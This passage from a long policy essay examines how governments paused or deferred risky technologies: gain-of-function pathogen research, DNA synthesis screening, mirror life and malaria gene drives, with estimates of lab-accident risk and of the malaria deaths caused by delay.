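The Los Angeles verdict is consistent with the National Academies' conclusions. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person, K.G.M. She could have been badly harmed even if the average effect on adolescents were zero. Because the verdict concerns only her, it is also poor evidence about adolescents in general. Meta argued that her difficulties came from her family life, and jurors cannot easily separate the causes after hearing about one person's life.

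Critics also doubt that design can be separated from content. They argue that endless scrolling through dull posts would harm nobody, so a claim about scrolling is a claim about the posts, the kind of claim Section 230 was meant to prevent. Appeals courts could overturn the verdicts if they accept that argument. The plaintiffs reply that the company alone decides whether a video starts automatically or a phone buzzes at midnight, regardless of what the video or message contains.

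Jury trials are also a slow way to set a standard. K.G.M. had been using the products for more than a decade by the time of the trials. The verdicts don't specify which features a company may keep, and a cautious company might respond by checking every user's age or by removing features that most people like. A statute or a regulator could set clearer rules for every company at once. But Congress had not passed such a statute, and the trials at least required the companies to hand over internal research and explain it under oath.

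## Research on dangerous pathogens, 2001 to 2026

Dual-use research is work meant to do good that could also cause great harm. A study of how a virus spreads may help health officials recognise a dangerous strain, but it could also help someone make one. The virus could also escape from the laboratory. The US government, which funds much of this research, spent years writing rules while the work went on. It twice halted part of the work, each time for longer than most people expected.

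In 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The National Academies then asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, how to keep terrorists from exploiting biological research. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report, proposed that scientists review seven kinds of worrying experiment before starting them, that journal editors consider security before publishing, and that the government appoint an advisory board. The committee wanted scientists to handle most of this oversight themselves, through the local committees that had overseen recombinant DNA work since Asilomar.

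The government announced the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, within months. It first met in 2005 and proposed a system of oversight in 2007, but federal agencies did not adopt one until March 2012. The government therefore practised permissive deferral for eight years. Laboratories had to follow safety and security rules for dangerous pathogens, but no general federal policy required anyone to consider whether the results could be misused.

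### The H5N1 dispute

A dispute over bird flu ended the delay. H5N1 influenza seldom infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. By 2011, two NIH-funded teams, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, had each made a version that could pass between mammals, and both wanted to publish their results.

That December, the advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The plan required a way to give the full results to health officials in countries where H5N1 was spreading, but no government had one. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored full publication. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and agreed to publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers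 were in print by the end of June.

The board had been asked to intervene when control was weakest. The viruses already existed, dozens of people had read the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Officials with doubts about the work could have acted far more easily before the NIH funded it, and later American policy mostly concerns the decision whether to fund such research.

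In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary moratorium on this kind of experiment. They meant it to last 60 days, but it lasted a year. Like the scientists behind the recombinant DNA pause, they were halting their own work, but they wanted time to explain the research and let governments decide what to do, and they did not plan any study of the risks. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two sets of American rules that followed in February 2013, a month after the moratorium ended.

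### The 2014 funding pause

In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. Neither lapse involved gain-of-function research, the disputed studies that give viruses new abilities. But The Scientist reports that the lapses prompted the White House to stop new federal funding that October for such studies on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. Officials asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

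The pause was to last until a new policy was adopted, with no set end date. According to Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, it stopped 21 projects. An agency could exempt work it judged urgently necessary for public health or national security. The NIH later exempted ten of the projects, five on influenza and five on MERS, which left eleven paused.

The NIH also commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits of gain-of-function experiments. Its report, finished in April 2016, found that most of these experiments added little or nothing to the pandemic risk posed by ordinary work on natural strains, while a small number could add a good deal. It also found that some of the experiments had benefits for vaccines and surveillance that other methods could not easily supply.

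Gryphon could tell which experiments were riskier than others, but it could not estimate how likely any of them was to start a pandemic, because too little was known about how often people make mistakes in laboratories.

This was the number the two sides most needed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins had published an estimate in 2014. They began with accident records from American high-containment laboratories, which suggested about 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per laboratory each year. They then assumed a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker would set off widespread transmission. Multiplying the two gives:

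0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

That is roughly one pandemic in every 800 to 10,000 years of work by a single laboratory. Fouchier replied that his laboratory was much safer than the average in those records, with extra containment and vaccinated staff. His figures implied less than one such outbreak in 33 billion years, so the estimates differ by a factor of more than three million.

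Fouchier was right that the average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one. But his estimate multiplies many small probabilities as if the precautions would fail independently, and a tired or badly trained worker can defeat several at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more believable, though it is based on only about four infections. Better data would have narrowed the gap between the estimates. The obvious source was a national system for reporting accidents and near misses, but the government didn't set one up during the pause.

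### Did the pause produce the knowledge it was meant to?

Study during the halt answered only some of the open questions. Sorting experiments by relative risk was useful because it allowed later rules to concentrate on a small group. But Gryphon's staff did this by reading papers and interviewing experts, which they could have done just as well while the research continued. The halt itself reduced the risk in the meantime and put pressure on everyone to reach a decision, but it produced no evidence. For accident rates, r in the worked example (the chance that study during a halt reveals the truth) was close to zero.

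The pause continued for nineteen months after officials received the advice they had been waiting for, so the study does not explain its length either. In May 2016, the advisory board recommended extra review for the few riskiest projects. The White House published guidance along these lines in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own framework that December. The NIH lifted the pause only after that, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reports.

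Under the new framework, the NIH referred proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen to a committee in the department. By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three. The first two were for work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

That number could mean that very little research was dangerous enough to qualify, which would fit Gryphon's findings. It could also mean that the NIH was missing cases, since the committee saw only what the agency sent. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the framework did not make clear when a more dangerous pathogen could be "reasonably anticipated". In 2016 the NIH had made a decision that looks bad in hindsight, concluding that the pause did not cover a bat coronavirus project that it was partly funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The project's viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes covid-19, but the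 NIH had largely left the researchers to judge what to expect.

The pandemic made research on dangerous pathogens a subject of national debate. In May 2024, the White House announced a policy that covered more pathogens and experiments than before, and gave institutions a year, until 6 May 2025, to prepare. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the policy was still narrower than a proposal from the year before. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), some researchers wanted an independent agency to make the decisions, while others warned against restrictive rules.

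### The 2025 order and its deadlines

On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the replacement was ready. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but several other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

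Critics of the pause had a point. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it is an unlikely candidate for a laboratory-made pandemic. It also kills more than a million people a year, and people with the disease have more to lose than most from a delay in research.

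The order set several deadlines, and the government missed them.

| Task | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for screening DNA orders | 3 August 2025 | Issued 5 November 2026 |
| Replacement for the 2024 policy | 2 September 2025 | Issued 20 July 2026 |
| Strategy for research without federal money | 1 November 2025 | In July 2026, still a matter for a working group to explore |
| Independent body to review proposals | 18 October 2026 | Projects still paused in mid-November |
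| Guidance for research institutions | 17 November 2026 | Still awaited in mid-November |

The last two dates come from the replacement policy, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bars federal funding for research that aims for any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, and recreating an extinct one. A project that only might produce such an outcome can go ahead if the independent body decides it falls outside the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

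The ban is less clear-cut than the title suggests. A footnote calls for officials to weigh possible benefits for vaccines and treatments against the harm, so reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether an experiment is banned. The policy also gives two deadlines for agency guidance, 120 and 180 days after publication. The later deadline would be 16 January 2027.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for years, as saying the rules could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

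The suspension has no fixed end. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects will stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for its researchers, still advised them to watch for the guidance. By then, scientists whose work stopped in mid-2025 had waited well over a year, and no further experiment or study could have shortened the wait.

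The NIH is rewriting the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. A draft from August 2026 would replace them with a policy covering many more kinds of biological hazard, but the agency had not finished the policy by mid-November.

### Were the pauses too broad or too narrow?

Critics say the pauses slow work that protects people from epidemics. To test a vaccine, researchers often need an animal that develops the disease, and sometimes they can get one only by adapting the virus to the animal. The 2014 pause covered MERS projects of this kind, which is partly why the NIH had to grant exemptions. Supporters of the H5N1 experiments also argue that knowing which genetic changes matter helps officials judge new strains from birds and other animals.

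The ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, makes the same complaint about the 2026 policy. It warned that shutting down the listed categories of research would "impede our ability" to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer would rather fund safer laboratories and better training. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports similar fears among infectious disease experts.

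Nobody has measured the loss from these pauses. The loss from the 2014 pause was probably modest, because it covered only three groups of viruses and nearly half of the projects got exemptions. I don't expect the loss from the 2025 suspension to be as small, because it is broader and has already affected research on treatable diseases.

Others think the pauses did not address most of the danger. Each applied only to federal funding, so companies, privately funded laboratories and scientists abroad with other sponsors could continue. The 2014 pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS, and the reviews that followed it covered three projects in about five years.

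Both complaints are fair. The rule is too broad because it stops tuberculosis research at a university, and too narrow because it lets a private laboratory do riskier work on influenza. The NIH could ease the first problem by granting quick exemptions, as it did in 2014, and Congress could fix the second by passing a law that covers everyone.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that make it to specification. A company can check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about synthetic DNA to 2002, when scientists used it to make poliovirus. Private groups had screening software ready by the mid-2000s, but companies could choose whether to use it, and federal guidance in 2010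 kept screening voluntary.

While screening stayed voluntary, the number of suppliers grew, and manufacturers began selling benchtop machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The Federal Register (2023) cites the spread of these machines as one reason for revising the 2010 guidance. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The 2025 order then required that framework to be revised.

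The new policy came out in November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers from 13 July 2027, and benchtop machines for making it from 11 October 2027. The suppliers must check their customers and screen orders with software tested by NIST, a federal standards agency. Until then, the older requirements apply.

The policy does not cover private buyers, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. It also leaves out many of the machines already in laboratories. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who worries that the rules apply only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to take back old ones, but they don't have to. If a requirement had taken effect in 2010, far fewer machines would already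 have been in laboratories.

Waiting also made some things easier. Screening software improved, and large suppliers came to support a law because companies that screen must compete with companies that avoid the expense. DuPont had a similar reason to want CFC limits that bound its rivals. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes support from both parties and industry, and thinks American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. In June 2026, scientists and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening. Bills to require it were pending in both houses of Congress that November. With so little opposition, the remaining delay is hard to justify as a search for evidence.

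### Mirror life

Scientists asked for restraint on mirror life before there was anything to regulate. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria and natural predators might not keep them in check. If so, an escape could harm people, animals and plants, and nobody could reverse it.

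The researchers thought that making a mirror organism was at least a decade away. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped. The group asked other researchers not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for them, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. It did not want to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as longer-lasting drugs.

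This halt sacrifices unusually little. In the worked example's terms, N (the average benefit of use) is near zero for years because no one can make the organism yet. Withdrawing a microbe that reproduces in the wild may be impossible, so it would be worth waiting even for a study with a modest chance of success. The halt also affects no existing factories or customers, whereas anyone regulating DNA synthesis now has to deal with both.

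The halt's weak point is the condition for ending it. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, but those studies may never prove that a whole mirror organism would be harmless, so a temporary halt could easily become permanent. For most people that would be a small loss, since drug research doesn't need mirror organisms. It would matter more if nervous funders also stopped supporting research on mirror molecules.

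By late 2026, American policy barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The July policy classifies this work as dangerous gain-of-function research but still allows private funding. 虎嗅网 reports that no government had passed a law against the research, and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

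## Gene drives, 2014 to 2026

A gene drive is an engineered genetic change that a parent passes to nearly all its offspring, compared with about half for an ordinary gene. Scientists hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The disease killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). About 95 per cent of the deaths were in Africa, mostly among children under five.

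As of August 2026, no self-sustaining gene drive had been released into the wild in Africa, according to Okumu in Think Global Health, and there is no public record of a release anywhere else. No treaty forbids one. Developers have held back because their mosquitoes are not ready and regulators want more evidence, so this is a restrictive deferral in practice, though no international body ordered it. The case is hard because a release might be impossible to undo, while waiting may lead to many deaths.

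### How a drive spreads

A mosquito has two copies of each chromosome and passes one at random to each offspring. If a new gene is on only one copy, about half the offspring inherit it. A gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers therefore stays about as common as it was at the start.

Most modern drives use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool in which a guide molecule leads a DNA-cutting enzyme to a chosen sequence. Scientists insert the instructions for both at the spot where the enzyme cuts. In the mosquito's reproductive cells, the enzyme cuts the same spot on the other chromosome. The cell repairs the break by copying from the first chromosome, including the drive. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) puts the resulting inheritance rate at more than 90 per cent.

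Let p be the drive's share of all the copies of that stretch of DNA in a population, and d the share of offspring that inherit it from a parent with one copy. If mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does them no harm, its share in the next generation is

p² + 2p(1 − p)d.

With ordinary inheritance, d is 0.5 and the formula gives p again, so the drive's frequency stays the same. If d is 0.95, the drive takes over the population within ten generations, which can be less than a year for a tropical mosquito.

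| Generation | Ordinary gene | Gene drive (d = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 1% | 37% |
| 8 | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

A drive can spread even if it harms the mosquitoes. Suppose carriers with one copy have a fraction c fewer offspring than other mosquitoes. A rare drive spreads if 2d(1 − c) is greater than 1, so at d = 0.95, c can be as high as 0.47. Natural selection would quickly remove an ordinary gene that did so much damage.

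This makes it possible to design a drive that reduces the number of mosquitoes. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London described one that makes females sterile if they inherit two copies. It spread to every mosquito in their cages within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed. Other drives leave the mosquitoes alive but stop them from transmitting the malaria parasite. Either kind can fail if a cell repairs the cut badly and changes the sequence the guide recognises, because the enzyme can no longer cut there. If the drive is harmful, mosquitoes with the altered sequence will have more offspring than the rest.

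Self-limiting designs fade unless people keep releasing insects. One approach, which uses no drive, is to release males with a gene that kills their daughters. Half of their sons inherit the gene, so the share of males carrying it halves each generation, from 16 per cent to 8, then 4, then 2. A "daisy-chain" drive splits the machinery into parts, each of which spreads the next. Nothing spreads the first part, so it becomes rarer and the chain eventually stops. These designs are easier to correct in Collingridge's sense, but someone has to keep paying for releases. Self-sustaining drives appeal to malaria researchers because they could keep working after funding ended.

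### From the first proposals to the 2018 decision

In 2003, Austin Burt of Imperial College suggested using genes that cut DNA to control wild populations, but such genes were hard to build. In July 2014, Kevin Esvelt, then at Harvard, and his colleagues explained how CRISPR could make gene drives practical in many species, publishing the idea before they had built a drive. In a companion article in *Science*, a group including Esvelt asked for public debate and a review of gaps in regulation while there was still nothing to release.

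The debate began only shortly before researchers built CRISPR gene drives. By March 2015, two biologists in California had described one in fruit flies, and by the end of the year other teams had built drives in yeast and mosquitoes. In the summer of 2015, scientists from several of the laboratories agreed on safeguards to stop modified insects from escaping.

The US National Academies published a longer assessment in June 2016. Its committee found too little evidence to support a release, but thought the possible benefits justified laboratory research and carefully controlled field trials. It recommended proceeding in stages, with an ecological risk assessment and public involvement in the decisions. Developers would therefore know what kind of evidence could support a release.

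That December, more than 160 environmental and other civil society groups called for a moratorium. Citing the precautionary principle, they argued that a drive could cross borders and nobody could recall it. Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity did not agree to a moratorium, but noted that their earlier request for a precautionary approach could also apply to some organisms with gene drives.

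The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met again in Egypt in November 2018 and adopted a more detailed decision. It called on governments to consider releasing a gene drive, even as an experiment, only after a sound risk assessment of the particular case and with measures in place to limit harm. It also called on them to seek the consent or involvement of affected indigenous peoples and local communities "where appropriate".

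Both sides claimed to have won. ETC Group, which campaigned for a moratorium, links in its *Convention on Biodiversity* (2018) to a news release headed "United Nations Hits the Brakes on Gene Drives". Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) takes the opposite view, which the wording mostly supports because a government that met the conditions could go ahead.

But the decision may have caused delay in another way. A campaigner quoted in Down To Earth's *The world gets a note of caution on gene drives introduction* predicted that responsible governments would wait for new guidance on risk assessment, which would take years to write. The guidance took six years. According to the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024), countries adopted it as voluntary guidance in late 2024. The wait probably did not delay a release, because no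 developer had a drive ready.

### Burkina Faso stops Target Malaria

Target Malaria, a research consortium that receives money from the Gates Foundation, had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012 and planned to test simpler modified mosquitoes before considering a drive. In 2019 it released sterile males there. Its next strain was a "male bias" mosquito, which fathers mostly sons. Only females bite, so a population with fewer of them should spread less malaria, but the modification has no drive and disappears over time.

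Target Malaria says that the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved a small release in July 2025, and that an ethics committee and the villages involved also approved it. The release took place on 11 August. A week later the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the whole project. According to APA News, officials sealed the buildings that held modified mosquitoes and planned to destroy the remaining samples.

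The decision followed a campaign by activists who considered the project a threat to the country's control over its own health policy (Adegoke, 2025, *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub*). The military government had also been pressuring other outside organisations (AFP, 2025, *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign*).

The halt makes little sense as a way of waiting for evidence. The mosquitoes could not spread the modification indefinitely, the trial would have provided local data, and Target Malaria's account lists no finding that would allow the trial to resume. But people can reasonably object to who runs such research, apart from the biology. Target Malaria was developing the mosquitoes, running the trial and talking to the villages, mostly with foreign money. Okumu argues that developers should supply the mosquitoes and safety data while independent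 African institutions run the evaluation.

### The votes in Abu Dhabi and Yerevan

In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, voted on a moratorium of its own. GMWatch's *No “undo button” for nature* (2025) reports that more than 90 organisations supported a moratorium. IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), a softened version of the motion, asked members not to consider releasing gene drive organisms for the time being, but did not demand an outright halt.

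The moratorium motion lost by one vote, according to Beyond GM's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). Members also approved a policy on synthetic biology, the broader field that includes gene drives. Revive & Restore, a group that promotes biotechnology for conservation, says the policy won 88 per cent of the vote and keeps innovation "on the table". The two votes suggest that many members accepted rules for judging these technologies but were still uneasy about releasing self-spreading organisms into nature. IUCN can't license or ban a release, so one more vote for the moratorium would have affected funding and reputations more than the law.

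The biodiversity convention's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Preparatory talks from 27 July to 1 August had found wide agreement on synthetic biology, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026). The convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) records that the conference adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) lists neither among the key outcomes, which were mostly about money and missed targets for protecting nature, though it would almost certainly have listed a worldwide moratorium.

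### What a year of delay could cost

A rough estimate of the malaria deaths a drive would prevent each year is the number of annual malaria deaths, times the share of them a drive could prevent, times the chance that it works.

The number of deaths is the most certain of the three. Africa accounts for 95 per cent of the 610,000 deaths, or about 580,000. This is still an estimate, because many people die without reaching a clinic.

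The most useful modelling of how much malaria gene drives could prevent is a 2024 study by Penelope Hancock and colleagues, several of whom belong to Target Malaria. They simulated using drives to reduce mosquito numbers in sixteen areas of West Africa. In the simulations, the targeted mosquitoes declined by an average of 72 to 98 per cent, depending on the area, but the effect on malaria depended heavily on which species the drive targeted. Combining a drive with vaccines and better bed nets prevented at least 60 per cent more cases than the vaccines and nets alone.

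If the vaccines and nets alone prevented 40 per cent of cases, adding a drive would prevent another 24 per cent of the original number, or two-fifths of the remaining cases. The drive would prevent about a quarter of the remaining cases if the vaccines and nets prevented 30 per cent, and 60 per cent if they prevented half. Applying these shares to deaths assumes that deaths fall in proportion to cases.

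The chance of success is mostly a guess, because no one has tested a drive outdoors. Any estimate has to account for the chance that mosquitoes become resistant, that other mosquito species keep transmitting malaria, or that governments refuse permission.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths | 300,000 | 580,000 | 700,000 |
| Preventable share | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 60% |
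| Expected deaths per year of delay | 7,500 | about 70,000 | 252,000 |

The high estimate is more than thirty times the low one, so the middle figure is too uncertain to quote as the number of deaths caused by the delay. It is also an average of two very different outcomes. On the middle assumptions, there is a 70 per cent chance that the year's delay causes no deaths, because the drive would have failed anyway, and a 30 per cent chance that it causes 232,000.

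The estimate applies only when a working drive exists and the delay prevents its use. A moratorium in 2018 would not have caused 70,000 deaths that year, because the mosquitoes weren't ready. It could have delayed the eventual release by discouraging research, but the resulting deaths would have occurred in the 2030s or later. Supporters of faster release sometimes multiply today's annual deaths by the number of years since 2014, which greatly exaggerates how many deaths the politics has caused so far.

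Delaying a release can save more lives than it loses if people use the time to improve the technology. Suppose other methods will end malaria in 20 years, deaths stay level until then, and a successful drive prevents 232,000 of them a year. Releasing the drive now gives a 30 per cent chance of 20 years of benefit. Waiting a year leaves 19 years, so it saves as many lives on average if it raises the chance of success to 31.6 per cent. Waiting ten years would have to double the chance to 60 per cent. On these assumptions, it is easy to justify a year of useful trials but not a decade of meetings. If further study also prevented ecological harm, that would be another reason to wait.

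### Other ways to fight malaria

Malaria deaths may fall before a gene drive is ready. At the 2018 conference, Alfred Oteng-Yeboah, a biologist who advises Ghana's government, asked whether people had "exhausted all the available means" of controlling mosquitoes. They had not, and the tools have improved since. WHO estimates that newer nets, vaccines and other measures prevented a million deaths in 2024. By April 2026, 25 countries were introducing malaria vaccines, and 84 per cent of new nets were next-generation models, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026).

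Burkina Faso made rapid progress against malaria without a gene drive. Reported malaria deaths fell 44 per cent, from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025 (allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026)). TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025* reports that the health minister partly credited preventive drugs for four million people, almost 15 million new mosquito nets and the extension of vaccination to every health district. The weather might explain part of a single year's decline, and reported deaths exclude people who died at home.

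The situation across Africa is worse. The world had nine million more malaria cases in 2024 than in 2023. Mosquitoes in 48 countries resist the insecticide most commonly used on nets, and malaria parasites are becoming resistant to the main drugs in at least eight African countries. Donors and governments spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, against a target of $9.3 billion. In October 2026 WHO was still warning that Africa would miss its malaria goals (allAfrica, *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals*, 2026).

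Better tools therefore reduce the harm of waiting for a drive only while someone keeps paying for them. A child needs a new net every few years and several doses of vaccine, but a successful drive would protect even villages that no health worker has visited in years. That difference is the strongest reason to continue the research even in countries where deaths are falling.

### Ecological risk

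Bassey-Orovwuje (2018), a Nigerian campaigner, warned that genes for female sterility might spread to pollinators or species that other animals eat. This seems unlikely, because mosquitoes do not breed with bees, and the drive needs a matching DNA sequence to cut. The drive would probably spread between the closely related mosquitoes that carry malaria, since some of them interbreed, but developers might welcome that.

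An imperfect natural comparison is the P element, a stretch of DNA that copied itself through the wild populations of one common fruit fly during the twentieth century until it was almost everywhere. The flies survived, and no one noticed any wider damage, though hardly anyone was looking. The P element had come from a different species of fly, so Bassey-Orovwuje's worry about genes moving between species is not absurd.

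A sudden fall in mosquito numbers might also affect the animals that eat them. A 2019 review by researchers connected with Target Malaria found no predator that depends on *Anopheles gambiae*, the main target. Independent ecologists should check that conclusion in the field. Another mosquito species might move into the vacant habitat and carry malaria or a different disease.

The most serious danger may be to people. Adults who catch malaria repeatedly develop partial immunity. If a drive suppressed malaria for ten years and then failed, many people would have lost that immunity or never acquired it, and the disease could be deadlier when it returned. Health services would need to prepare for this even if the drive did no ecological harm.

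In 2017 Esvelt and Neil Gemmell argued that self-sustaining drives were too invasive for most conservation work and said it had been a mistake to suggest them. A drive meant for rats in New Zealand could spread to countries where the rats are native. Esvelt had earlier proposed using a second drive to overwrite a faulty one, but this would require another release, had not been tested outdoors, and would leave some engineered DNA behind. The case for accepting these risks is much stronger for malaria than for pest control.

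### How much can people learn without a release?

Scientists can learn a good deal about the drive itself in cages, where they can measure inheritance, look for resistance and see whether a population collapses. In Tanzania, the Ifakara Health Institute and Imperial College tested mosquitoes with a malaria-blocking genetic change against parasites from local patients. The change can act as a drive only when the mosquitoes also get the cutting enzyme from another strain. In June 2026 a leader of the project presented the technology to a national health conference (allAfrica, *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*, 2026).

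Releases of modified mosquitoes without a gene drive can show how far the males travel and whether wild females mate with them. Such releases can also test whether fewer mosquitoes means less malaria. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* describes research intended to inform larger trials of that kind.

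So r, the chance that study during a halt reveals the truth, is fairly high for questions about inheritance and behaviour. It is low for how ecosystems respond over many years and how well a drive keeps working across a continent, because a cage has no birds or migrating mosquitoes, and a self-limiting insect may disappear before slow effects begin.

Answering those questions would eventually require testing a drive outdoors. The most cautious start would be a daisy-chain drive on an island. But even a small first trial of a self-sustaining drive could become a full release if a few mosquitoes crossed the water on the wind or in a boat. The case for a limited trial in the worked example depended on harm staying among the trial users, which no one can guarantee with a self-sustaining drive. Regulators should therefore require nearly as much evidence before such a trial as before general use.

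Rosen argues in *Mosquitoes are a choice* that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people need the courage to use it. That argument is premature for gene drives because developers still need field evidence.

### Who can end the waiting

Each national government decides whether to allow a release on its territory. The European Union has already ruled out gene drives within its borders, according to Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* WHO can publish guidance and recommend a product but cannot authorise it. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* (Thizy, Coche and de Vries, 2020) found that several international bodies were already exploring how to evaluate the technology. None of these bodies can authorise a release on a country's behalf.

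Country-by-country approval works badly for gene drives because they can cross borders. If Uganda approved a drive, mosquitoes could carry it into Kenya or the Democratic Republic of the Congo even if those countries objected. The biodiversity treaty's biosafety protocol requires governments to notify and consult neighbours about an accidental spread that could do harm, but it doesn't give the neighbours a veto. A government can stop research at home, as Burkina Faso did, but it cannot keep out a neighbour's drive.

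Consent within a country is also difficult, because a village cannot exempt one household from a change to the local mosquitoes. *On the question of gene drives, "Africa will have the ultimate say"* asks whether people in Uganda even know that their opinion is being sought. If they don't, an agreement between a ministry and a research consortium is a poor substitute for their consent. Families who lose children to malaria haven't consented to the delay either, and a fair process would have to listen to them as much as to people who fear the release.

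Okumu proposes that national authorities approve trials, independent African researchers run them, and WHO and the continent's health agencies coordinate them. The rules for funding, monitoring and stopping a trial would be public from the start. This seems the most practical way to end the wait, though neighbouring governments would also need to agree before mosquitoes with a self-sustaining drive were released. Equatorial Guinea, which is considering drives with the University of California Malaria Initiative, could be an early test of the approach. In Uganda, Target Malaria is still working with strains that have no drive, and in August 2026 it had no plans to release any mosquitoes.

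## How often early warnings were right, and what early restriction cost

A handful of famous cases can't show how often waiting is a mistake. People remember that CFCs damaged the ozone layer while governments hesitated, and that ordinary recombinant DNA experiments turned out to be safe, because both stories were dramatic. A few researchers have studied larger numbers of cases. The European Environment Agency, which gathers environmental evidence for the EU, concluded that governments have often acted too late. Some economists worry more about useful products that regulators held back.

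### The "Late lessons" reports

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers fourteen hazards, including asbestos, X-rays, overfishing, CFCs and BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people. The editors put the same questions to a specialist on each hazard. According to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the specialists described when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did or failed to do about it, the costs and benefits, and any lessons.

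Some warnings came long before action. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. But officials in 1898 knew far less than later officials did. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* distinguish risk, where people know both the possible harm and its probability, from uncertainty, where they know only the possible harm, and ignorance, where they know neither. By these definitions, mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, was a case of ignorance until 1959, and asbestos disease was a known risk from 1965. A lack of evidence may excuse part of the delay before 1965, but not the 34 years after it.

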